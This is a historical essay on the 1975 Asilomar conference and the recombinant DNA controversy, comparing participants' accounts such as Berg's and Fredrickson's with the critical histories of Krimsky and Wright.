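# Insider and critical histories of Asilomar and the recombinant DNA controversy

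## What happened at Asilomar and in the years around it

In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference center in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss whether and how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA that they had put off the previous summer. Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a living cell will copy the result. The participants agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, issued detailed rules that built on their recommendations.

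Scientists and officials who took part have usually described these events as a profession regulating itself responsibly before anyone was harmed. Many historians and social scientists instead see a small circle of experts who defined the problem in technical terms and kept control of the decisions. The argument has lately reached a new audience because writers on AI governance often propose Asilomar as a model. Both sides are interpreting the same technique and the same years, 1971 to 1976.

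### Making recombinant DNA

To study or use a gene, a biologist needs many identical copies of it. Bacteria are good at making copies, because a bacterium copies its DNA each time it divides and passes it to both daughter cells. The biologist has to get the foreign gene into the bacterium in a form that the bacterium will copy as it does its own DNA.

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped organize the conference, explained the procedure for fellow scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). The biologist starts with a vector, a small DNA molecule that can copy itself inside a cell. The vector is often a plasmid, a ring of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome, but phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, also work. The biologist cuts the ring open with an enzyme and cuts the foreign DNA in the same way. Both now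 have "sticky" ends that pair with each other, so the foreign fragment fits into the gap in the ring. A second enzyme seals the joins. The biologist then puts the ring into a host cell, generally of the species that the vector came from, and lets the cell multiply. The descendants of one such cell form a clone, and each carries the foreign DNA.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Biologists worked with a laboratory strain called K-12, which appeared harmless and did not normally settle in the gut. But it survived passage through the gut and might transfer its plasmids to resident bacteria on the way. Nobody could confidently predict what a gut bacterium carrying, for example, a few virus genes would do once it escaped the laboratory.

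Biologists turned to containment, meaning measures that keep engineered organisms from escaping the laboratory or surviving outside it. Physical containment relies on laboratory features such as safety cabinets, filtered air and showers at the exit. For biological containment, biologists weaken the organism so that it dies outside the laboratory.

### The SV40 plan and the objections of 1971

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working on a monkey virus called SV40. Researchers had isolated it in 1960 and soon found that it caused tumors in hamsters. It could also make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells. Vaccine makers had accidentally given SV40 to millions of people in the 1950s by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, but there was no sign that it had made the recipients ill.

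Berg's laboratory planned to join SV40 to a plasmid and use the hybrid in two ways. David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow, wanted to know whether the virus could carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells and whether those genes would work there. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, meant to put the hybrid into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would make copies of SV40 genes for study. The historian Doogab Yi, who has reconstructed her part in detail, writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and told the class that her group was close to genetic engineering.

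Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled and telephoned Berg on June 28. SV40 caused tumors in animals and *E. coli* lived in people, so he worried that a bacterium with SV40 genes might spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population. Because bacteria reproduce, a leak might not become diluted as it spread, as a leak of ordinary chemicals would. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

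Berg did not at first see a real danger. He asked colleagues, including virologists at the NIH, and some felt there was a line researchers should not cross until they knew more. In late 1971 he postponed the bacterial half of the plan. By then Jackson had joined SV40 to the plasmid in a test tube, which Yi counts as the first recombinant DNA from two wholly unrelated sources. Nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into any cell. The following year Mertz found a much easier way to make such hybrids. When someone at a meeting in August 1972 asked whether she had tried hers in *E. coli*, she answered that she had sterilized them in an autoclave.

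### The 1973 meeting and the Gordon Conference letter

Berg also asked Pollack to help him arrange a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses. It was held at the same conference center on January 22–24, 1973, so some historians call it "Asilomar I." About 100 scientists attended, nearly all American, and they found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. The fullest dated account of the meeting, and of most of what followed, comes from Donald Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH when it issued its rules. Yi presents the meeting as one about recombinant DNA research with tumor viruses. That seems slightly oversimplified, since Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, notes that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments.

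The participants argued about how much risk was acceptable, and for whom. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, could not accept those deaths so easily, because the people who died might have no connection with the research.

Meanwhile the technique was getting simpler. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis showed that an enzyme called EcoRI left sticky ends on whatever DNA it cut, so biologists could join almost any two pieces. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to combine two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and got *E. coli* to copy the result.

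Boyer reported the experiment that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained. The next morning the participants who had not yet left took about half an hour to vote to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine. In an early draft, Singer and Söll (1973) wrote that certain hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, and proposed a study committee. *Science* published the final letter in September.

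By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Biologists could now move animal DNA into bacteria, and many wanted to.

### The Berg letter and the moratorium

The Academy asked Berg to lead its inquiry. On April 17, 1974, he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted to move quickly because, as Time's *Doomsday* reports, scientists had been writing to ask for plasmids, and some of them planned the same tumor virus experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled. Berg also remembered Norton Zinder saying that if they had "any guts at all", they would tell people not to do such experiments.

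They did so in a public letter, which came out at a press conference on July 18 and in *Science* on July 26. The seven had become eleven by then, and the new names included Cohen and Boyer. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

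- **Type 1** experiments would create plasmids that gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. The type also covered new combinations of resistance to antibiotics in medical use.
- **Type 2** experiments would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Mertz's experiment would have been one of these.

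The signers asked scientists to "carefully weigh" plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, because many animal cells contain stretches of DNA in common with certain tumor viruses. They did not ask anyone to stop these experiments. The moratorium therefore never covered all recombinant DNA research, and experiments like Morrow's with frog DNA fell outside it.

The signers also wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and they wanted an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

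The moratorium began with the Berg letter in July 1974, seven months before the conference, where the question was whether to end it. Some later accounts reverse this order. Even Yi, whose chronology is otherwise careful, says in his introduction that participants in the 1975 conference called for the pause, and cites the 1974 letter as evidence.

The pause was voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum around the world, pledging to stop his Type 1 work and arguing for tighter restrictions. The NIH established its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which would write the American rules, on October 7, 1974, before the conference met.

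### Four days in February 1975

Berg chaired the organizing committee. The other working members were David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. The Academy sponsored the conference, and the NIH's cancer institute and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

Attendance at Asilomar is commonly given as 150 scientists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, who organized the conference, list 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the news media. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) gives a total of 150, including 16 members of the press. Both counts leave 134 people who were not journalists, so the records differ only in the number of reporters. The 134 include several lawyers and a number of officials, so the common figure of 150 scientists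 is too high.

The conference ran from February 24 to 27. Baltimore opened it by telling the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to. Three working groups were to propose rules, and Fredrickson describes how differently they approached the task. The group on plasmids and phages, under Richard Novick, produced a long and cautious scheme on Tuesday. Watson responded that the moratorium should end without restrictions of that kind, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months, given that he had signed the letter. The virus group produced two pages. On the first, all but one of its members said that existing rules for moderate-risk cancer viruses would be enough for most experiments. The second was a dissent by Andrew Lewis of the NIH, who wanted animal virus experiments to wait for safer vectors. A day later the group had moved some way toward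 his position and endorsed both physical and biological containment.

On Tuesday afternoon, Brenner made the case for biological containment. If biologists could breed bacteria and vectors that died outside the laboratory, much of the argument about walls and air filters would matter less. A group of phage specialists stayed up that night and drafted a design for a safer phage by morning.

On Wednesday the participants heard the report on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, and that evening lawyers spoke about liability. The organizing committee spent the rest of the night on a provisional statement, which the participants received the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Brenner forced an early vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and it passed overwhelmingly. The participants argued over the details until the lunch bell.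 When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, one witness counted about four hands against, although Fredrickson names five opponents: Watson, Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Two of the five had signed the Berg letter. Cohen complained that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

### Matching containment to risk

The committee revised the text over the spring, the Academy approved it on May 20, and *Science* printed it on June 6. The central proposal of Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, was that containment should be part of the design of every experiment and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, using a four-step scale. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they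 recommended that precautions start high and change as evidence came in.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Laboratory | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and slight | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism, unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | As above, plus restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
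| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | As above, plus gloves, lower air pressure than outside, cabinets for all transfers | Appreciably weakened outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks, showers on exit, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

An experiment's risk level depended largely on the source of the DNA. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature was rated a minimal risk because it did nothing new. Using DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was rated a moderate risk because that DNA was more likely to harbor viruses that could infect people. The conference statement placed a few experiments outside this scale and advised against them for the time being: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than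 ten liters of any recombinant organism that could make a harmful product.

The provisional statement was guidance for individual scientists until governments produced their own codes. In the United States, the RAC held its first meeting the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules, which the NIH accepted.

### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The permanent rules took another sixteen months. A subcommittee under David Hogness, one of the signers of the Berg letter, wrote a first draft, and the full RAC revised it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Most critics who wrote in thought the revised version was too lax. A second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, wrote another draft, and in December the RAC compared all three texts and voted on them item by item. Fredrickson put the result to a public meeting in February 1976, with advisers from law, ethics, consumer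 affairs and environmental work. He issued the guidelines on June 23.

They separated the two kinds of containment that the summary statement had combined at each level. Physical containment now ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant good practice in an ordinary laboratory. P2 and P3 added equipment and restrictions, and a P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 was an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. The four correspond roughly to the minimal, low, moderate and high levels of 1975.

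Biological containment for work with *E. coli* K-12 had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 work used the standard strain with existing vectors. EK2 required a deliberately weakened system, such as a strain that needed special nutrients or that bile salts would kill, and laboratory tests to show that the inserted genes almost never survived elsewhere. An EK3 system was an EK2 system that had passed further tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 and EK3 system.

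Mertz's experiment to put the whole of SV40 into *E. coli* shows how this worked. Under the Berg letter it was Type 2, so scientists were to hold off. The summary statement classed it as moderate risk and allowed it in a moderate-risk laboratory, provided that the host and vector had a demonstrably limited ability to grow outside it. Those organisms were still in development in early 1975, so in practice the experiment had to wait, but only until they were ready.

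Singer describes the additional steps a scientist would have had to follow under the NIH guidelines. The scientist would first check the list of forbidden experiments. It included cancer viruses that the National Cancer Institute classed as moderate risk, but the institute classed SV40 as low risk, so the experiment was permissible. The scientist would then look up the containment required for the source of the foreign DNA. An animal virus required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, so a stronger laboratory could make up for a less thoroughly tested organism, and vice versa. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, which left only P4 with EK2. There were few P4 facilities, and the NIH had certified only a handful of EK2 systems, including a crippled strain called χ1776 with either of two plasmids. If the scientist then isolated a clone and showed that it contained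 no harmful part of the virus, later work could move down to P3 with EK2.

Other experiments had less strict requirements. Cloning a random mixture of DNA fragments from a bird required P3 with EK2, but a scientist who first purified a single harmless fragment to 99 percent could drop one step on either scale. Cloning DNA from a harmless bacterium that naturally exchanged genes with *E. coli* required only P1 with EK1.

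The SV40 case also shows that the rules had become stricter since the conference. Work that had required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened organisms now required either the highest grade of laboratory or a grade of organism that did not exist. The NIH acknowledged more generally in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA Research* that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978, when the NIH began to relax them.

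Scientists had to describe the hazards and their precautions when they applied for grants, their institutions had to set up biohazard committees, and the NIH's scientific reviewers checked the applications. The NIH enforced the guidelines through its control of funding. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains, the original version applied only to research that the NIH supported and did not have the force of law, although other federal agencies later agreed to hold their own grantees to the same standard. It did not cover companies that spent their own money. Singer, writing in January 1977, expected most of them to comply voluntarily.

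## The participants' account: scientists acted responsibly before any harm

The organizers of Asilomar told much the same story for decades. In their account, researchers noticed a possible danger in their own work and stopped. They discussed it in front of reporters and wrote strict rules, which they relaxed once they knew more. No one was harmed, and the research survived. Berg and Singer (1995) tell the story most compactly in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, written for the conference's twentieth anniversary. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH from 1975 to 1981, supplies most of the documentation in his 1991 chapter and a memoir completed in 2000.

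Taken as an argument, the story has several parts, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Raising the alarm

In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg stressed that the warning came from scientists, rather than from the politicians, religious groups or journalists readers might expect. The chronology supports this. Pollack's telephone call, the request from Ziff and Sedat, the Gordon Conference letter and the Berg letter all came from people who worked with DNA or viruses.

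At 78, Berg told Discover magazine that the first warning, a call from Pollack, had annoyed him and that he had told Pollack to go to hell before deciding he could not know the experiment was completely safe. If anything, this supports the insider account, since a colleague's criticism changed what a senior scientist did and no regulator had to step in.

Berg and Singer also stress that in 1974 nobody could point to a single injury from recombinant DNA, whereas governments sometimes regulate an environmental hazard only after it has done dramatic damage.

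The best reason to worry was ordinary laboratory habits, which Berg describes in an oral history recorded in 1997, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (2000). Biochemists grew *E. coli* in five-gallon jugs and poured some of it down the drain. They sucked virus solutions into pipettes by mouth. After the 1973 meeting recommended regular blood tests for people who handled tumor viruses, nearly everyone in Berg's laboratory turned out to have antibodies to SV40, even though he had fitted the laboratory with filtered air and safety hoods. The antibodies meant that the virus had infected them, though a cancer epidemic remained hypothetical. Once EcoRI made recombinant DNA easy, many more people with no training in handling germs could take up the work.

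### Giving up experiments

Berg and Singer and the National Library of Medicine all say that everyone observed the moratorium. Baltimore, for instance, set aside polio studies that used the new technique, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in *Distillations* magazine.

No one reported a breach, but nobody inspected the laboratories, so universal compliance is hard to prove. An episode in Fredrickson's chapter gives some grounds for caution. Andrew Lewis, later the lone dissenter in the virus group, had found natural hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a cause of respiratory infections, that could reproduce by themselves. In August 1971 Watson, whom Lewis had never met, complained that Lewis had not shared samples and listed ways to force him to. Lewis sent them the next month, but he pressed the NIH to make recipients sign a memorandum acknowledging the hazard and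 agreeing to precautions. The NIH eventually did, and a number of the researchers who signed broke the agreement, even though it was a much milder promise than the one in the Berg letter.

Still, a plausible reason the moratorium held is that, as Fredrickson points out, scientists have to publish to get credit for a discovery, and a biologist who secretly did a Type 2 experiment could hardly have published it. In France, a government research agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews in the summer of 1974, so compliance there was not left to conscience.

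Berg accepts that the scientists' caution slowed some research but doubts that much was lost. He argues that hardly anyone could have cloned human genes immediately, and that in the meantime people learned to work under hoods and stopped pipetting by mouth. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the conference and the RAC together delayed research by two or three years at most.

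Fredrickson is more concerned about the drawbacks of the Asilomar rules, writing in his preface that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". To find out whether a kind of experiment was dangerous, somebody had to do something like it, and the rules made the most worrying experiments the hardest to do. Kourilsky, who voted against the statement, later asked how anyone could learn the reality without experimenting, and so taking some minimum of risk.

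### Writing cautious rules with reporters in the room

Reporters at Asilomar from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Science*, *Nature*, *Rolling Stone* and other outlets agreed to file nothing until the conference ended. The organizers taped the sessions for an archive and offered to switch off the recorder for any speaker who asked, but none did. Reporters could make their own tapes to write from, but not to broadcast. Fredrickson says the coverage was generally laudatory when the embargo lifted.

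The insiders have much better evidence than memory for this part of the story, because the tapes survive and Fredrickson used them. The tapes show that the meeting was unusually open to scrutiny for a scientific one. It is less clear that the presence of sixteen reporters under embargo amounted to public debate. Walters grants that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting "semi-private", though he regards these as details.

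There is also good evidence that the participants were cautious. Baltimore said in his opening remarks that hazards mattered more to the discussion than benefits, and the organizers had asked for little talk of benefits. The group on animal DNA put every "shotgun" experiment, in which a biologist clones random pieces of an organism's whole genome, into its highest hazard class. That dismayed researchers who would now need one of the few high-containment laboratories. Berg and Singer admit that the participants had little data, but argue that people in that position should start with strict rules.

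The scientists had other motives besides conscience. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, spent part of Wednesday evening describing negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the research. In response, according to Fredrickson, the scientists resolved to unite and show the world that they could finish what they had started.

Berg makes fairly modest claims about the ethics of what the scientists did. In the oral history he says he did not think he had been courageous. He and his colleagues saw a public health problem, and he concedes that by limiting themselves to it they weakened any claim to an especially high ethical standard. He and Singer insist that they deliberately left the wider ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because its applications to people, animals and plants were still so speculative.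 Berg told Discover that criticism of that choice was legitimate.

The idea of Asilomar as a model is older than the Asilomar statement. On the first afternoon, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, told the participants that their moratorium would be a moral precedent and a model for how science should handle such issues. He also told them that the government would ultimately set the policy, which anniversary tributes tend to leave out.

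### Loosening the rules and keeping public trust

Berg and Singer think other regulators should follow the example of the recombinant DNA guidelines, which began strict but "allowed for timely relaxation" as knowledge accumulated. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and students were doing some of them in good high schools. Berg and Singer complain that strict rules elsewhere sometimes stay in force long after everyone knows the risk is minimal.

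"Timely" overstates how quickly the guidelines were revised. Walters recalls that by the beginning of 1979 Singer herself was worried that they were loosening too slowly and that the RAC was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency. He blames the lack of a clear procedure for revision in the 1976 guidelines, which meant that a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. Congress and an activist secretary of health may have slowed revision further.

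The rules loosened quickly in the early 1980s. By then some of the Asilomar organizers wanted to abolish the RAC, which they had once strongly supported, and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. The claim that the rules followed the evidence therefore fits the full seven years well, though it fits the first three rather badly.

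Berg's claim to Discover that the conference "did gain the public's trust" is less well supported. He and Singer note that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation, although members of Congress had introduced 16 separate bills by 1978, according to Distillations. But the failure of those bills doesn't show that the public trusted scientists. Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill after heavy opposition from scientists. Fredrickson, the main government witness on the subject, remembers more than half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" before relations mended. Walters dates the settlement from 1979, when a larger RAC with a wider range of viewpoints became the accepted overseer, which would give much of the credit to people who were not at Asilomar.

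Berg's better argument is about what would have happened if he and his colleagues had kept quiet. Science for the People, a left-leaning group with many scientist members, was already campaigning in Boston against claims that certain genes predisposed people to crime. Berg believes the group would have exposed recombinant DNA as a first step toward the genetic manipulation of people. Because the scientists spoke first and were visibly trying to deal with the problem, the charge lost much of its force and the research went on.

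This seems to me a plausible reading of the politics, though nobody can test it. It is also a strategic justification, and a hostile historian could quote it almost unchanged.

### Insiders who thought the alarm was a mistake

Watson drew the opposite conclusion from the same politics. He had signed the Berg letter and suggested the international meeting. After the 1973 meeting he was worried enough about feline leukemia viruses to ban them from Cold Spring Harbor, the laboratory he directed. By the time of the conference he considered himself a "jackass" for having signed. Distillations also quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". In 1977 he compared the affair to the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. He thought scientists had frightened themselves with imagined dangers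 and brought on the threat of legislation. In 1978 he wrote two pieces titled *Trying to bury Asilomar* and *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

He and John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization, who had also been at Asilomar, then assembled *The DNA Story* (1981), a documentary history of the controversy. Kirkus Reviews described its subject as a decade of "frenzied attempts" in the United States and Europe to legislate control of the research, with "media madness" as well. The book covers the same early events as Berg's account, but presents the scientists' warning as the trigger for a panic. Readers who don't share the editors' opinion of the documents can still use them, bearing in mind that the editors selected them.

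Berg suspects that Watson changed sides partly because of money. Cold Spring Harbor was moving into tumor viruses, and under the Asilomar rules Watson would have had to build expensive secure laboratories to stay competitive. Berg offers this as a cynical guess and adds that Watson may sincerely have decided the first alarm was rash. He also says Watson would never have admitted to an economic motive. Yet Watson had openly raised the cost of safety at the 1973 meeting, where he said that the National Cancer Institute must either pay for it or declare the viruses harmless.

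Lederberg's objection was narrower. When the plasmid group presented its long scheme, he warned of its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". His concern was compatible with favoring caution, and it proved partly right when Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the NIH guidelines into local law and several members of Congress tried to do something similar nationally.

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, thought the meeting had the wrong experts. He asked the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. A few months later he described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". He told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had nevertheless voted for the statement because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so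 could not be completely negative. The near-unanimous vote probably included others like his.

### Berg's answer about regret

In March 1977 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg on public television whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said he had tried to avoid such hypothetical questions. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," he answered, but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again. Around the same time, he wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues.

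In February 1978 he drafted a revision of the Berg letter. It reported more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment, and said that the past four years had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published it because the push for legislation was already fading.

By the 1997 interviews he had settled on a firmer answer, that the scientists had misjudged the risk but that raising it had left everyone better off in the long run. Distillations reports that he grew prouder of the conference as he aged, although he also said, "We bungled things." Baltimore also came to think that matters would have been much worse if they had kept silent. The confidence of the anniversary essays came after the danger to the research had passed; in 1977, when the outcome was still uncertain, the leading insider would not say that he would do it again.

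### What recollections can establish

Memoirs are good evidence for the order of events, the reasons people gave one another, and what it felt like to be there. Kourilsky remembered the conference as exciting and confusing, with some basic questions dealt with "in great disorder, or not confronted at all", which would be hard to learn from a published statement. The quality of such evidence depends a good deal on who is remembering and when.

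Fredrickson did not attend Asilomar. He became NIH director that July and first visited the site in February 2000. He wrote about the conference as a historian would, using the tapes, archives, earlier books and interviews with eleven participants. He had his own diaries for the years after it, but in writing about those years he was also defending his own decisions.

Berg was present throughout, but his memory sometimes fails him on important points, most clearly on whether his laboratory planned to put SV40 into *E. coli*. In the oral history he first says that the laboratory decided against it because a bacterium carrying cancer genes might escape. Later in the same interviews he says that the laboratory never planned this and that somebody else had raised it as a risk. Speaking to Discover, he again described the aim as putting new genes into both human and bacterial cells. Yi's reconstruction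 of Mertz's plan shows that the denial is wrong.

Berg's denial that he had planned the experiment is understandable, because he was answering a suggestion that he had tried to clone DNA before Cohen and Boyer but had not known enough to succeed. His first hybrid, it turned out, could not have copied itself in *E. coli*. But if he had never planned the experiment, he gave up nothing by postponing it, and the insider account would lose its first example of restraint.

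Berg's account of how the Berg letter gained some of its signatures is also kinder than the one Fredrickson repeats from the journalist John Lear. Berg remembers that Cohen, Boyer and two Stanford colleagues saw what his group had decided and asked to add their names, for reasons he could only guess at. In Lear's version, Cohen discovered that the group included no plasmid experts, feared that it would single out his field, and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg then telephoned and asked him to join, which makes the signatures look more like a bargain than they do in Berg's account.

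Berg also misdated the criticism in hindsight. He told Discover that people began comparing the scientists to a fox guarding a chicken coop only eight months after the conference, after the guidelines came out. The guidelines came out sixteen months after the conference, and critics had already raised the complaint while it was under way. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, whose signers doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

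Hindsight is the largest source of distortion. Berg and Singer appeal to "literally millions of experiments" without incident, and Berg later raised the figure to billions. But Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the conference must ignore both the failure of the feared hazards to appear and the large amount of useful knowledge that followed, because the participants could not have known about either. A good safety record cannot show whether they were prudent or, as Watson thought, foolish.

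The insider case still holds under Fredrickson's rule, and is arguably stronger. Walters makes it in roughly that form, arguing that scientists in 1973 and 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, but knew that infectious microbes and tumor viruses could endanger laboratory workers, so it was reasonable to deliberate before going ahead with at least some experiments. He compares their openness with the reassurances the public received about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS, and about the safety of beef while evidence mounted that mad cow disease was reaching people.

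## Krimsky and Wright: experts defined the problem and kept control of it

Walters defends the scientists' decision to stop and deliberate. Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), the first full-length critical histories, focus more on what the scientists chose to deliberate about and who got to decide afterwards. Krimsky and Wright both thought that molecular biologists had narrowed a large public question about genetic engineering to one about laboratory safety, which they could answer themselves. Krimsky mostly explains how this happened, while Wright asks who benefited and why governments dismantled most of the resulting controls within a few years.

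### The authors and their archive

Krimsky drew partly on his own experience in *Genetic Alchemy*. He taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, near Boston, and had sat on the RAC and the citizens' board that reviewed the research for the city of Cambridge. Wright was a historian of science at the University of Michigan and an activist with Science for the People, the group whose open letter had asked the conference to prolong the moratorium. She traveled from another state to attend Cambridge's first public hearing on the research in June 1976, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber 2025), a history of the archive that she and Krimsky both relied on.

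That archive, the Recombinant DNA History Collection at MIT, began with a lecture Baltimore gave to an MIT audience on November 6, 1974, three months before the conference. He said that scientists were stuck between their own interests and the public's. The historian Charles Weiner admired their effort to regulate themselves, but he wondered how anyone could exclude the public from a matter that ought to concern it. A tape of the lecture became the first item in his collection. Between 1975 and 1979, he and Rae Goodell, who studied how scientists use the media, recorded interviews with 122 people, including 36 who had been at Asilomar. They also gathered about 5,000 documents.

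These interviews have a big advantage over Berg's from 1997 because most of Weiner's subjects spoke while Congress might still have passed a law and somebody might still have fallen ill. They could not yet tell the story as a success. The collection has helped correct at least one insider's memory. Berg later denied that Mertz had planned to put SV40 into *E. coli*, but Yi shows that she had, based partly on an interview Mertz gave in March 1977.

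The disadvantage is that Weiner wanted the collection to undermine the idea of science as neutral and value-free, and he sometimes steered his interviewees. When he asked John Tooze whether the safety rules were adequate, he added that safety was only the immediate issue and that the larger one concerned "our view of the world and its future". Leber criticizes him for thinking surprisingly little about his double role as interviewer and witness. Krimsky and Wright also had a double role, since both gave interviews for the collection and later used it as historians.

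### Krimsky: from genetic engineering to laboratory containment

Krimsky starts from a much broader worry than escaped bacteria. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard isolated a single gene from a bacterium and used the occasion to warn the public that manipulating human genes could do social and ethical harm. Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT, taught a course on how such techniques might serve medicine, eugenics and the military, and asked who would decide how to use them and on whom. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that some people feared new biological weapons or invasive organisms. By the early 1970s journalists were using the term "genetic engineering" freely. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a comparison of the German and American debates, scientists often disliked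 the term because its negative connotations drew attention away from the medical benefits.

Most of this had dropped out of the official discussion by 1975. Each step toward the narrower question looked sensible to the people who took it, so the omission didn't require a conspiracy.

Mertz, for example, had taken Signer's course and knew the wider arguments well; Krimsky called her a "MIT-type middle-of-the-road radical". She had reservations about her SV40 project but went ahead partly because, as she said in a 1977 interview, putting DNA into *E. coli* was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes". Pollack then telephoned and raised a much closer danger, an infection that might happen within months. The redesign of human beings was decades off, if it happened at all, so it was natural to deal with the risk of infection first.

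Once experts defined the danger as infection, the remedy was containment, and this changed who seemed qualified to speak. Anyone could have an opinion on whether people should redesign living things, but judging whether a particular strain of *E. coli* needed an air lock took some knowledge of biology.

The conference then divided the subject among working groups by the type of DNA their members studied. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist and one of Krimsky's harshest reviewers, thought Krimsky's account of these groups helped explain the outcome. In Davis's retelling in *Storm over Biology* (1986), the plasmid group's long scheme began with broad concerns about the environment and some philosophical matters, but then sorted experiments into six levels of hazard with corresponding levels of containment.

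The scientists who took charge of this technical problem were not especially expert in it. Norman Zinder, who signed the Berg letter, told Weiner in September 1975 that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for protecting an investigator from infection. Krimsky quotes the interview, and it helps his case a good deal, because if containment was a matter for specialists, the obvious ones were people who worked with infectious disease. Molecular biologists had a claim to the subject because the experiments were theirs.

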